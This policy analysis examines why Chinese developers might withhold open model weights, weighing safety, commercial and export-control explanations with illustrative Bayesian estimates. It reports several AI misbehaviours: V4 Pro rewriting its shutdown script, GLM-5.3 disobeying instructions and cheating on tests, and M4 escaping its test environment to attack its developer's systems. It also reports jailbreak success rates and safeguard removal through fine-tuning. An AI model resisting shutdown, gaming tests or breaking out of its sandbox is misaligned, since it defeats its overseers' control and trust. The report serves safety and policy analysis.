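Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview, release a weaker version and suspend Fable 5 because the weights never left its control. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up these options.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up most of its safeguards, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI could monitor and change, but a developer can't monitor users who retrain a downloaded model on their own computers.

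Hosted models usually have a second layer of protection, separate software that screens requests and answers. DeepSeek notes in its new risk policy that these guardrails aren't included with the weights (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). When Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization commissioned by DeepSeek, tested whether V4 Pro would resist being switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them (Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026).

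The shutdown figures warrant some caution because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. The results on deliberate attacks are more useful. When testers kept adapting their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

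A cautious developer also has to consider what other people could turn the model into. When Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2's weights were already public. In principle, anyone with enough computing power, data and skill could have made a similar improvement without disclosing it, so tests at release may seriously understate the eventual danger.

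Some protections do survive publication. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text.

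Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is much harder for hacking, because writing an exploit takes much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which is what customers pay for. A developer worried about biology might therefore filter its data and publish the weights, while one worried about hacking has few options besides weakening the model, delaying it or withholding the weights. The safety explanation is most plausible when the withheld model is very good at hacking.

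### What Chinese developers have promised

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed domestic safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test models by attacking them before release and disclose more about their safety work. These commitments are vaguer than the Seoul ones because they don't define a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a signatory could keep every promise and still publish the weights of a very dangerous model.

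The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI filled some of this gap in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "yellow line" thresholds are early warnings, after which the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Its "red line" thresholds mark intolerable risks, at which the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The laboratory tested recent models from several countries that month and found that none had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed the yellow line for hacking.

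The framework is not binding, but it has influenced at least one major developer. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 refers to the red-line categories in the framework's second version. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for apparently not testing its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

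DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed public account of when a leading Chinese developer would withhold weights for safety. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area. A model could therefore be harmless in biology but in the highest tier for cyberattacks.

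| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, stricter safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models in that area | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

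DeepSeek may also release an L2 model in stages, and says it will favour safeguards that still work after publication, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The tiers compare a new model with what is already available. This makes sense because publishing a model that is weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3 gives attackers little they couldn't already download. But it also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. If MiniMax published a much better hacking model tomorrow, DeepSeek could then publish anything up to that level under L1. The policy partly guards against this by requiring assessors to record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk.

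If Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax stopped publishing, the strongest open model would stay the same while DeepSeek's own models improved. Under the comparison, DeepSeek's next flagship might then fall into L2, and DeepSeek might delay it even though the company had become no more cautious. Safety rules like these could lead one developer to stop publishing because others had, much as commercial incentives could.

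The strictest tier will rarely apply while Chinese models trail American ones. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so V4 Pro would probably fall in L1. Such a policy would matter much more if DeepSeek caught up with the best American models.

It is hard to judge whether DeepSeek will follow the policy. The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but its members are employees of a company that wants to release its models. 刘 notes that self-imposed rules like these have not yet been tested by a conflict between safety and commercial interests.

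The policy promises that each model card, the public document that accompanies a release, will summarize the test results, including those from outsiders, and give the reasons for the release decision. If DeepSeek sold a new model through its API but withheld the weights, the card should help US officials understand why. Omitting the reasons would itself be suspicious.

### Which developers publish tests

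Chinese developers have usually published more about performance than about danger. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, is almost entirely about performance. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, from that summer, compares the model with other Chinese models on how well it resists harmful requests. That comparison tests refusals, which users can remove, and shows little about how much damage the model could do without them.

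DeepSeek described safety tests of R1 in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after it published the weights. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro is much more thorough. Concordia AI designed the tests and compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and DeepSeek couldn't change the findings. But Concordia AI published the results in late November, more than three months after the official version of V4 Pro came out, so they couldn't have influenced that release.

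Z.ai published its own hacking scores with GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights because of them. MiniMax has described what its M4 model did in testing and says it restricted the public version. These are the clearest cases in which a Chinese developer has disclosed a dangerous capability and limited a release because of it.

### How Kimi K3 performed

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One part used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability, tries to turn it into a working exploit, and earns credit for each stage it reaches.

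Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight hacking model in June. The final stage, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker often gains little from an exploit that stops before this stage, so the difference in practical danger between Kimi K3 and those American models was larger than the overall scores suggest.

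The other part was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The whole attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of it.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
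| Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was much closer to Mythos Preview by this measure than on exploits. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no active defenders, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

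The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They had switched off the American closed models' safeguards for the comparison, but didn't need to for Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Either it thought that level of danger was tolerable, or it cared more about the benefits of publication.

### The claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos

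Several weeks before the test of Kimi K3, news outlets ran headlines saying that GLM-5.2 had already caught up with Mythos. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, traced the claim to tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Both found that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos when looking for software vulnerabilities.

This was largely true of finding flaws but misleading about hacking in general. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Z.ai's figures in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.3*. But GLM-5.2 was weak at the later stages of hacking, as its ExploitBench score shows. CAISI judged its overall cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released publicly in February. UK AISI agreed on short tasks, but found that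 GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

That put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Chinese developers were catching up, but as of June, Z.ai had not published anything like Mythos.

Less capable models can still do damage. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to make GLM-5.2 ignore its safeguards. Hugging Face also used the model defensively, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped American models from helping. A developer sincerely worried about hacking could therefore decide that publishing does more good than harm.

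### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos. Z.ai reported in the model card that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai can't have been entirely surprised, because it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported. It may have expected the model to get better at finding bugs, but not that the same training would teach it to write exploits so well.

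During the two-week delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, a response that resembled Anthropic's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI kept for their most sensitive capabilities.

Z.ai also changed the licence. GLM-5.3 is not under the permissive MIT License, and companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service (IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026)). That requirement would cover Amazon and Microsoft, which already screen customers, but not a criminal group running the model on its own servers. It looks like weak protection against misuse, though it could give Z.ai some leverage over its largest commercial rivals.

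Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was powerful. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular found that it succeeded in multistage attacks, and that in separate tests it disobeyed instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In Anthropic's tests, it came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*).

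GLM-5.3 was still easy to misuse after the two weeks of hardening. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making the release of open weights look reckless. But even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, that would have protected the public only until someone retrained it, so extra safety training was never likely to remove the danger.

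In late August, Z.ai published a model close to the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier. That release is probably the best evidence against the safety explanation. If fear didn't stop Z.ai from publishing that model, it is hard to see why it would stop a developer from publishing an ordinary flagship.

Z.ai could reasonably reply that the same capability had become less dangerous in the meantime. Defenders had spent those months fixing flaws that Mythos Preview found, and American companies were already selling better models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with CAISI's estimate of four months. A developer several months behind can let the leader discover the dangers and give defenders time to respond. It loses that advantage if it takes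 the lead, or if its model has a dangerous skill that no American model has shown.

### What MiniMax held back from M4

MiniMax may have reached that point with M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model it launched in early December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in testing, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported breaks. It also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. M4 combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and the company then strengthened its internal defences.

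These findings would frighten most developers. A company that publishes a model able to break into the company's own systems has to expect somebody to use it for that. The model would also endanger Chinese banks and hospitals, which use much of the same open-source software as everyone else. The Chinese police could then question MiniMax about why it had published a tool that criminals used against those banks.

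MiniMax responded by restricting some capabilities in the public version and offering them separately to a small number of compliant research institutions in China. This is the closest Chinese parallel to Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview, since both developers found a dangerous ability, gave vetted organizations access to it and released a weaker version to everyone else. If MiniMax publishes the weaker version's weights, though, outsiders might be able to use further training to restore some of what it removed, just as Z.ai used it to raise GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

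The restriction to domestic institutions could also have other explanations. MiniMax can check a Chinese laboratory more easily than a foreign one, and Anthropic had likewise favoured American organizations. The state might also want to keep a new way of breaking codes inside China because intelligence services could use it. Ma's article does not name the institutions, and some Chinese research institutes work for the military.

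### When a developer and the state share a worry

A dangerous capability can therefore lead a developer to withhold a model and a government to demand control of it. In the US, Anthropic acted first and the government followed two months later. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might "make the same calculation as the US" as its open models approached Mythos.

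The Chinese government could be involved in a developer's decision to withhold weights in several ways. A developer might report an alarming test result to officials, who then tell it not to publish. Officials might request the tests themselves. Or the developer might withhold the weights because it expects the government to object. The AI Industry Alliance works closely with a research institute under the industry ministry, so even the voluntary safety commitments have some official involvement. MOFCOM was discussing limits on unreleased models with Z.ai weeks before Z.ai announced its delay, and MOFCOM's October draft lists malicious code among the technologies to be controlled.

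Chinese officials would have good reasons of their own to worry. Webster suggests that if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad, China could face recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic. He also points out that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Those who have both may already be able to attack China without a better open model, so even a frightening test result might not persuade Beijing to stop a release.

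US officials would have to investigate separately whether a model was dangerous and who decided to withhold its weights. An official announcement that the model was dangerous would not show who made the decision, and the danger could be real even if the state made it. Independent tests could assess the danger if the model were available through an API, as Kimi K3 was in July. To establish who made the decision, officials would need to know whether the developer or a ministry had raised the concern.

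Chinese developers might also be alarmed by events in the United States. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems become dangerous in unexpected ways, American developers will probably find out first, and that Beijing may be counting on this to give it time to block Chinese releases. A serious accident with an American model could then make several Chinese developers and the ministries cautious in the same week, even if none of them had found anything alarming in a Chinese model.

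## What each explanation predicts

Beijing is unlikely to announce that it has stopped a developer from publishing weights, and the developer may not explain itself either. Gradient Flow expects the earliest real sign of Chinese restrictions to come from how the major developers ship their next models, not from a sudden ban. US officials would therefore have to reason backwards from things they can check, such as who can still buy the model and what it costs. The six explanations differ on these points, though on some of them less than one might hope:

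| What officials can check | Business | Shortage | Content regulation | Export control | Military | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access abroad | Continues | Older models only | Continues | Continues | None, or a weaker version | Vetted or closely monitored |
| Use inside China | Continues | Older models only | Late, limited or suspended | Continues | None, or a weaker version | Vetted or closely monitored |
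| How many developers stop | One, and others may follow | Those that lost the most chips or data | Many | Many | One or two | Those with the most dangerous models |
| Older and smaller models | Still appear | Still appear | Small ones stop too | Still appear | Still appear | Still appear if weak in the dangerous skill |
| Prices | Rise | May rise | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
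| Published tests | Performance | None for the missing model | Performance | Performance | None | Dangerous abilities too |
| Staff and papers | Fewer technical details | No new limits | No new limits | Limits on travel and papers | Strictest limits | Dangerous details left out |

A lasting price rise would stand out, because Chinese developers were still competing aggressively on price in June, as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. But a shortage of servers can also raise prices, so the change in a model's price after its weights are published would be more useful evidence. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). It plans to release the weights after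 safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks. Once other companies can host M4, any fall in its price will show roughly what exclusive access was worth to MiniMax. If the price barely moves, revenue was probably not a big reason for the wait.

Officials can infer less from releases of small models. On the same day, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters. Five of the six explanations predict that such releases will continue, so the releases are evidence against only the sixth, content regulation.

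A missing technical report is also weak evidence. According to 程, DeepSeek promises a report only where it considers one appropriate. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* points out that the company doesn't commit to publishing its full safety analysis for models in its strictest tier either, so outsiders might learn that DeepSeek thought a model too dangerous without learning why.

Policymakers can infer more from a detailed paper than from the absence of one. MiniMax has described how M4 moves most of its working memory from scarce, expensive memory chips to ordinary storage drives, and how this helps it run on Huawei's processors. If the Chinese government were guarding M4 as a national secret, it would hardly have let MiniMax explain this publicly.

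### Why API access abroad is the best clue

If a developer stops publishing weights but sells online access to its new model to the public in both China and the US, the model must exist, so the developer isn't just late, and the PLA hasn't reserved it. The CAC probably hasn't objected, since Chinese customers can use the model. The main remaining explanations are money and export control. Both are consistent with selling access, because a developer that withholds weights to make money has to sell access to earn any, and MOFCOM's proposed controls exclude API access, as AsiaOne reported.

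Fear of misuse doesn't explain well why a developer would withhold its weights but sell unrestricted API access to everybody. Few criminals own enough hardware to run a flagship model, but API customers use the developer's hardware. Selling unrestricted access would therefore offer the dangerous ability to far more people than could run the weights themselves.

The fit is much better if the developer monitors what its customers do, which it can't do once they have the weights. DeepSeek's policy relies on this difference. According to 刘, the company holds that risk depends on a model's inclinations, the resources it can use and the setting it runs in, as well as its abilities. DeepSeek could therefore sincerely judge the same model safe enough to sell through an API but too dangerous to publish.

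So officials need to know how the developer runs its API, which they can easily test. They could open ordinary accounts, send the kind of requests that British and American testers sent to Kimi K3, and see whether the service refuses the requests, asks for identification, or closes the accounts within a week. A company that feared hackers would misuse its model wouldn't knowingly let an anonymous customer build exploits with it. Safeguards that exist but fail would be weaker evidence that the company lacks this fear, because sincere developers also build bad safeguards.

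Both the business explanation and export control predict API access, so to tell them apart, officials could look at whether the developer will install the model on a foreign customer's own servers. A company that only wanted money would do so at the right price, and installing models on customers' machines was Z.ai's main business in 2024. Under MOFCOM's draft, installing a restricted model abroad would need an ordinary licence. If Z.ai kept installing a model for Chinese banks but turned down a bank in Singapore that offered to pay more, export control would be the more likely reason.

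### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues like these. An official starts with a probability for each explanation, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all six gives the new probabilities:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ sum of these products for all six explanations

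Take two cases. In Case A, one developer sells a new flagship by API without publishing its weights, while the others go on publishing. In Case B, several developers do this within one quarter. All the priors and likelihoods below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them:

| Main reason for the missing weights | Prior | Likelihood of A | Probability after A | Likelihood of B | Probability after B |
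|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.50 | 0.30 | 91% | 0.10 | 36% |
| Shortage | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 3% |
| Content regulation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% |
| Export control | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.50 | 55% |
| Military | 0.02 | 0.02 | Under 1% | 0.10 | 1% |
| Safety | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% |

In Case A, the business explanation's score is 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. That is about 91% of 0.1645, the sum of all six products.

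The pattern suits a profit-seeking company well, but its likelihood is only 0.30 because such a company has other options. Webster notes that when Alibaba published Qwen3.8, it followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host the model. The shortage explanation gets only 0.02 because a developer with no finished model has nothing to sell. If the model is finished and only servers are scarce, publishing helps because other companies can run the model on their own computers, as an expert told Scientific American. Export control gets 0.05 because a government that wanted to keep strong models at home would seldom stop just one developer.

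The 0.02 likelihood for safety is the easiest number to dispute. It is based on the assumption that a developer worried about safety would usually restrict the API as well. DeepSeek's policy makes "API now, weights later or never" a normal outcome of a safety review, and other developers may copy that policy. If the likelihood for safety were 0.30, the same as for business, the probability of the business explanation would fall to 80% and that of the safety explanation would rise to 13%.

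Further evidence could then reverse the order. Suppose the developer also publishes alarming results from its own tests, and an official thinks a company worried about safety is ten times as likely to do this as one that only wants revenue. The safety explanation would then be about 1.6 times as likely as the business explanation. M4 is close to this situation, although ten may be too high, because a company can also advertise a model by calling it frightening.

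### When several developers stop together

In Case B, export control becomes the most probable explanation, at only 55%. It starts out 0.3 times as probable as business (0.15 against 0.50), but the evidence is five times as likely under it (0.50 against 0.10), so it ends up 1.5 times as probable as business. An official who acted as though Beijing had ordered the stop would still have a 45% chance of being wrong.

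The result also depends heavily on the priors. An official who already distrusted Beijing might start with a probability of 30% for export control and 35% for business. The same evidence would raise that official's probability for export control to 76%. Two people could reason correctly from the same reports and still disagree about whether to treat the stop as a Chinese government decision.

A more serious problem with Case B is that the likelihood of 0.10 for business is based on the assumption that several companies would rarely change their commercial strategy in the same quarter. They might do so quite often if something changed for all of them, such as a sudden increase in the supply of Huawei chips, because developers with more servers have more to gain from keeping customers to themselves. Better software could have the same effect. MiniMax claims that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers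 three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, when both generate 100 tokens per second. If competitors achieved similar gains, several companies could serve many more of their own customers at once.

If a shared shock like that raised the likelihood under the business explanation from 0.10 to 0.30, the probability of that explanation would return to about 63%, and the probability of the export control explanation would drop to 32%. Officials should therefore check whether chip supplies, prices or investors' demands have recently changed across the industry before blaming Beijing.

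It would also be a mistake to count each developer as a separate piece of evidence, because the companies don't decide independently. Each one's decision to close makes closing more profitable for the rest. So if one closed model favoured the export-control explanation by two to one, we couldn't multiply those odds to get eight to one from three closed models.

Something like Case B has already happened on a small scale. In spring 2026, MiniMax kept its M2.7 model closed shortly after Z.ai did the same with GLM-5 Turbo, and Alibaba was reportedly moving in that direction. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* gave a commercial explanation, that the companies had used free models to win users and now wanted revenue, and called the shift "selective, not universal". Z.ai and Alibaba both published weights for flagship models that summer, which would be odd if the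 government had told them to stop.

Safety concerns could also produce Case B. Developers at a similar level tend to reach a dangerous ability within months of each other, and a frightening test result at one company would lead the others to examine their own models more closely. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* mentions speculation that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos could bring the open era closer to its end, though its own forecast is a mixture of open and closed models. The illustrative 0.05 for safety in Case B would be too low if several developers were close to a dangerous ability at the same time.

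### What continued release shows about Beijing

US officials can also try to learn from the weights that do appear. Webster argues that the Chinese government can certainly stop a release, so its officials can't have thought that releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was unacceptably dangerous. If he is right, every new release is some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate.

This works only if the relevant officials knew what the model could do and acted before it was published. Moonshot may have published Kimi K3 while MOFCOM was still deciding. The ministry had recently discussed options that went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), and Gradient Flow wrote that month that officials had decided nothing.

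Suppose, again for illustration, that there was a 30% chance that senior officials would find a given model unacceptable once they understood it. If they would stop such a model 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule its release lowers that chance to about 4%, and Webster's conclusion is nearly safe. If they would stop it only 40% of the time, because nobody had tested it or two ministries disagreed, its release lowers the chance only to about 20%.

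If Chinese officials had never heard of a danger, rather than being slow to act on it, Webster's statement that they didn't consider it unacceptable would still be true. But Washington couldn't infer that Beijing had weighed the danger and accepted it, which is what an American official would most want to know.

But Beijing very likely knew how capable K3 was. British and American testers published their results before Moonshot released the weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, had already said publicly that he was surprised Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out after Webster wrote, supports his view even more strongly. Z.ai itself announced the danger two weeks before releasing the weights, which gave officials a warning and time to act, and MOFCOM had already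 been discussing restrictions with the company.

Releases since October are better evidence than the release of K3 was, because developers must now register exports of listed technology with MOFCOM. The ministry should at least know that a release is coming, although it would learn little about how well a model can hack from the form's answers on recipients and value.

Even a well-informed decision to allow a release wouldn't show that officials considered the model harmless. Webster points out that they could require a developer to reduce a danger without banning publication. The developer might have agreed in private negotiations to remove an ability before the release, in which case foreigners would see only the weaker model.

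Ball's surprise is also useful for judging the theory behind predictions that Beijing would intervene. Several strong models have now come out, and each release should have made observers who expected intervention less confident in that theory. Webster thinks Americans may misunderstand how Chinese leaders see threats, and compares the wait for a crackdown to waiting for Godot. That seems a fair criticism of confident predictions, but it doesn't show that a crackdown won't come, because a government that has allowed many releases can still stop the next one.

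### Several motives at once

The six explanations in the calculations above are competing accounts of the main reason the weights are missing. Officials can define "main reason" more precisely by asking whether the developer would have published the weights without it.

M4 shows how hard it can be to tell why a developer delayed releasing a model's weights, because several explanations fit. MiniMax sells access to M4 and reports persistent shortages of computing power during its development. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, which is above MOFCOM's proposed limit, and it attacked the company's own systems in testing. If two of these reasons were each enough to delay the weights, an American policy aimed at only one would fail even though that motive was real, because the other would still be enough.

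A company's motives can also change while a model is closed. It might withhold the weights because of a frightening test result, find that exclusive access is profitable, and then cite the need for more tests as a reason to keep withholding them. MiniMax has promised to publish M4's weights after its evaluations, and what it does then will be better evidence of its motives than the promise. If it reports that M4 passed and still doesn't release the weights, safety will be a much less plausible explanation than it is now.

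### Reasons that companies and officials give in public

A stated reason is evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when it was false. Citing safety is weak evidence because many developers that wanted revenue would cite it too, since it sounds responsible and would not offend Chinese officials. If the chance of citing safety were 0.9 for a developer worried about safety and 0.6 for one seeking profit, the statement would favour the safety explanation by only 1.5 to 1. In the version of Case A where safety had a likelihood of 0.30, that would reduce the odds favouring the business explanation over safety from about six to one to about four to one.

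Chinese state media make safety a more attractive reason for developers to give. Ma presents the delays at MiniMax and DeepSeek as responsible conduct, and quotes a Chinese academic who says they don't amount to abandoning open source. The same academic accuses some Americans of using security against competitors. If MOFCOM had quietly blocked a developer from releasing its weights, the developer could expect equally friendly coverage if it blamed safety testing.

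Official reassurance is no more reliable. After MOFCOM published its draft, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Whether or not officials intended to stop a future release, they would want companies and foreign customers to believe this.

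Safety concerns are harder to fake when a developer has to act against its own interests to show them. A developer that turns away paying customers, or gives outside testers a version without safeguards and lets them publish what they find, is probably worried about more than revenue. Releasing the weights on a date announced in advance also costs money if exclusive access is profitable. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek says it keeps its safety evaluation teams strictly independent of the teams that manage releases. That would make a false safety finding harder to arrange, but only employees can tell whether the teams are really independent.

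### Refusals that nobody announces

Chinese authorities could also control exports by leaving licence applications unanswered, while the developer tells customers that the weights need more work. According to a second-hand account on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, companies whose applications fail in China's existing AI filing system often get very little explanation. The source is weak, but if it is right, some developers waiting for an export licence might not know the reason for the delay.

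To US policymakers, this would look almost exactly like Case A. The developer would sell its flagship through an API without publishing the weights, while competitors with smaller or less capable models would go on publishing theirs. The likelihood of 0.05 for export control in Case A is based on the assumption that the government would rarely stop just one company. If officials decide model by model and without announcements, 0.20 might be more reasonable. The probability of the export control explanation would then be 16% instead of 5%, and that of the business explanation would be 80%.

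The sizes of the models that are still released might be the best evidence of silent refusals. If developers stopped receiving licences for models above MOFCOM's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters, they would have a strong reason to build flagships of 1.9 trillion, and the largest open-weight models would start to cluster just below the limit. A company worried about revenue or hackers would have no reason to choose that size. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, however, so a single flagship under the limit would be weak evidence, and officials would need to see several developers stop just short of it.

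## Releases that were late, withheld or later opened

In early April 2026, six Chinese models that programmers had expected to download had no public weights, and some commentators suspected that the government had told the developers to hold them back. Within three weeks, four Chinese developers had published new flagship models. This is the closest Chinese developers have come to a general stop, and their release dates show that a few ordinary delays can be mistaken for a policy.

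### The spring 2026 delays

*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten open releases from January and February 2026, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5. In early March, *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described a busy month for new flagships, with DeepSeek's V4 the main one still to come.

Then several developers began selling models without publishing the weights. In March, Z.ai released GLM-5 Turbo, a faster version of GLM-5, under a proprietary licence. MiniMax launched M2.7 through its API on 18 March. Soon afterwards, Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only on its own cloud.

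AI Productivity, a small news site, gave the most alarmed interpretation in *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026). The article listed six missing models and noted that normally fierce competitors had all paused open releases within about 60 days, with nearly identical promises to publish later. It suggested that regulators might have given them all the same guidance, or that each company had decided separately that openness was no longer worthwhile. It described outright coordination as less likely but possible.

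Other observers blamed financial pressure. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers could no longer afford to give away their best work. It counted about $100 million of Gulf investment in MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI. A blog post, *Chinese AI model delays end casual open weight era*, also blamed trouble with chips, which could delay several developers at once without anyone instructing them to wait.

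The developers said little. gentic.news' *Minimax to Release Open Weights in Two Weeks, Highlighting Chinese Startup Momentum* (2026) recorded a promise from MiniMax on 22 March. The page is AI-generated and misdates the announcement, so it is poor evidence, though it fits the promises that AI Productivity described. MiniMax had not explained the missing weights by 5 April, according to AI Productivity (2026). Z.ai was more precise and planned to publish GLM-5.1 on 6 or 7 April, according to AI Productivity's *Zhipu AI to Open-Source GLM-5.1 Model Weights on April 6-7* (2026).

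Z.ai published its model's weights under the MIT License on 7 April, the same day VentureBeat ran *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* MiniMax released the weights of M2.7 on 13 April, 26 days after launching the model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April. Peremptory's *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days* judged all four competitive with Western frontier models at programming.

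Comparing these dates with each developer's previous open flagship explains much of the apparent coordination:

| Developer | Previous open flagship | April 2026 release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5, 11 February | GLM-5.1, 7 April | 55 |
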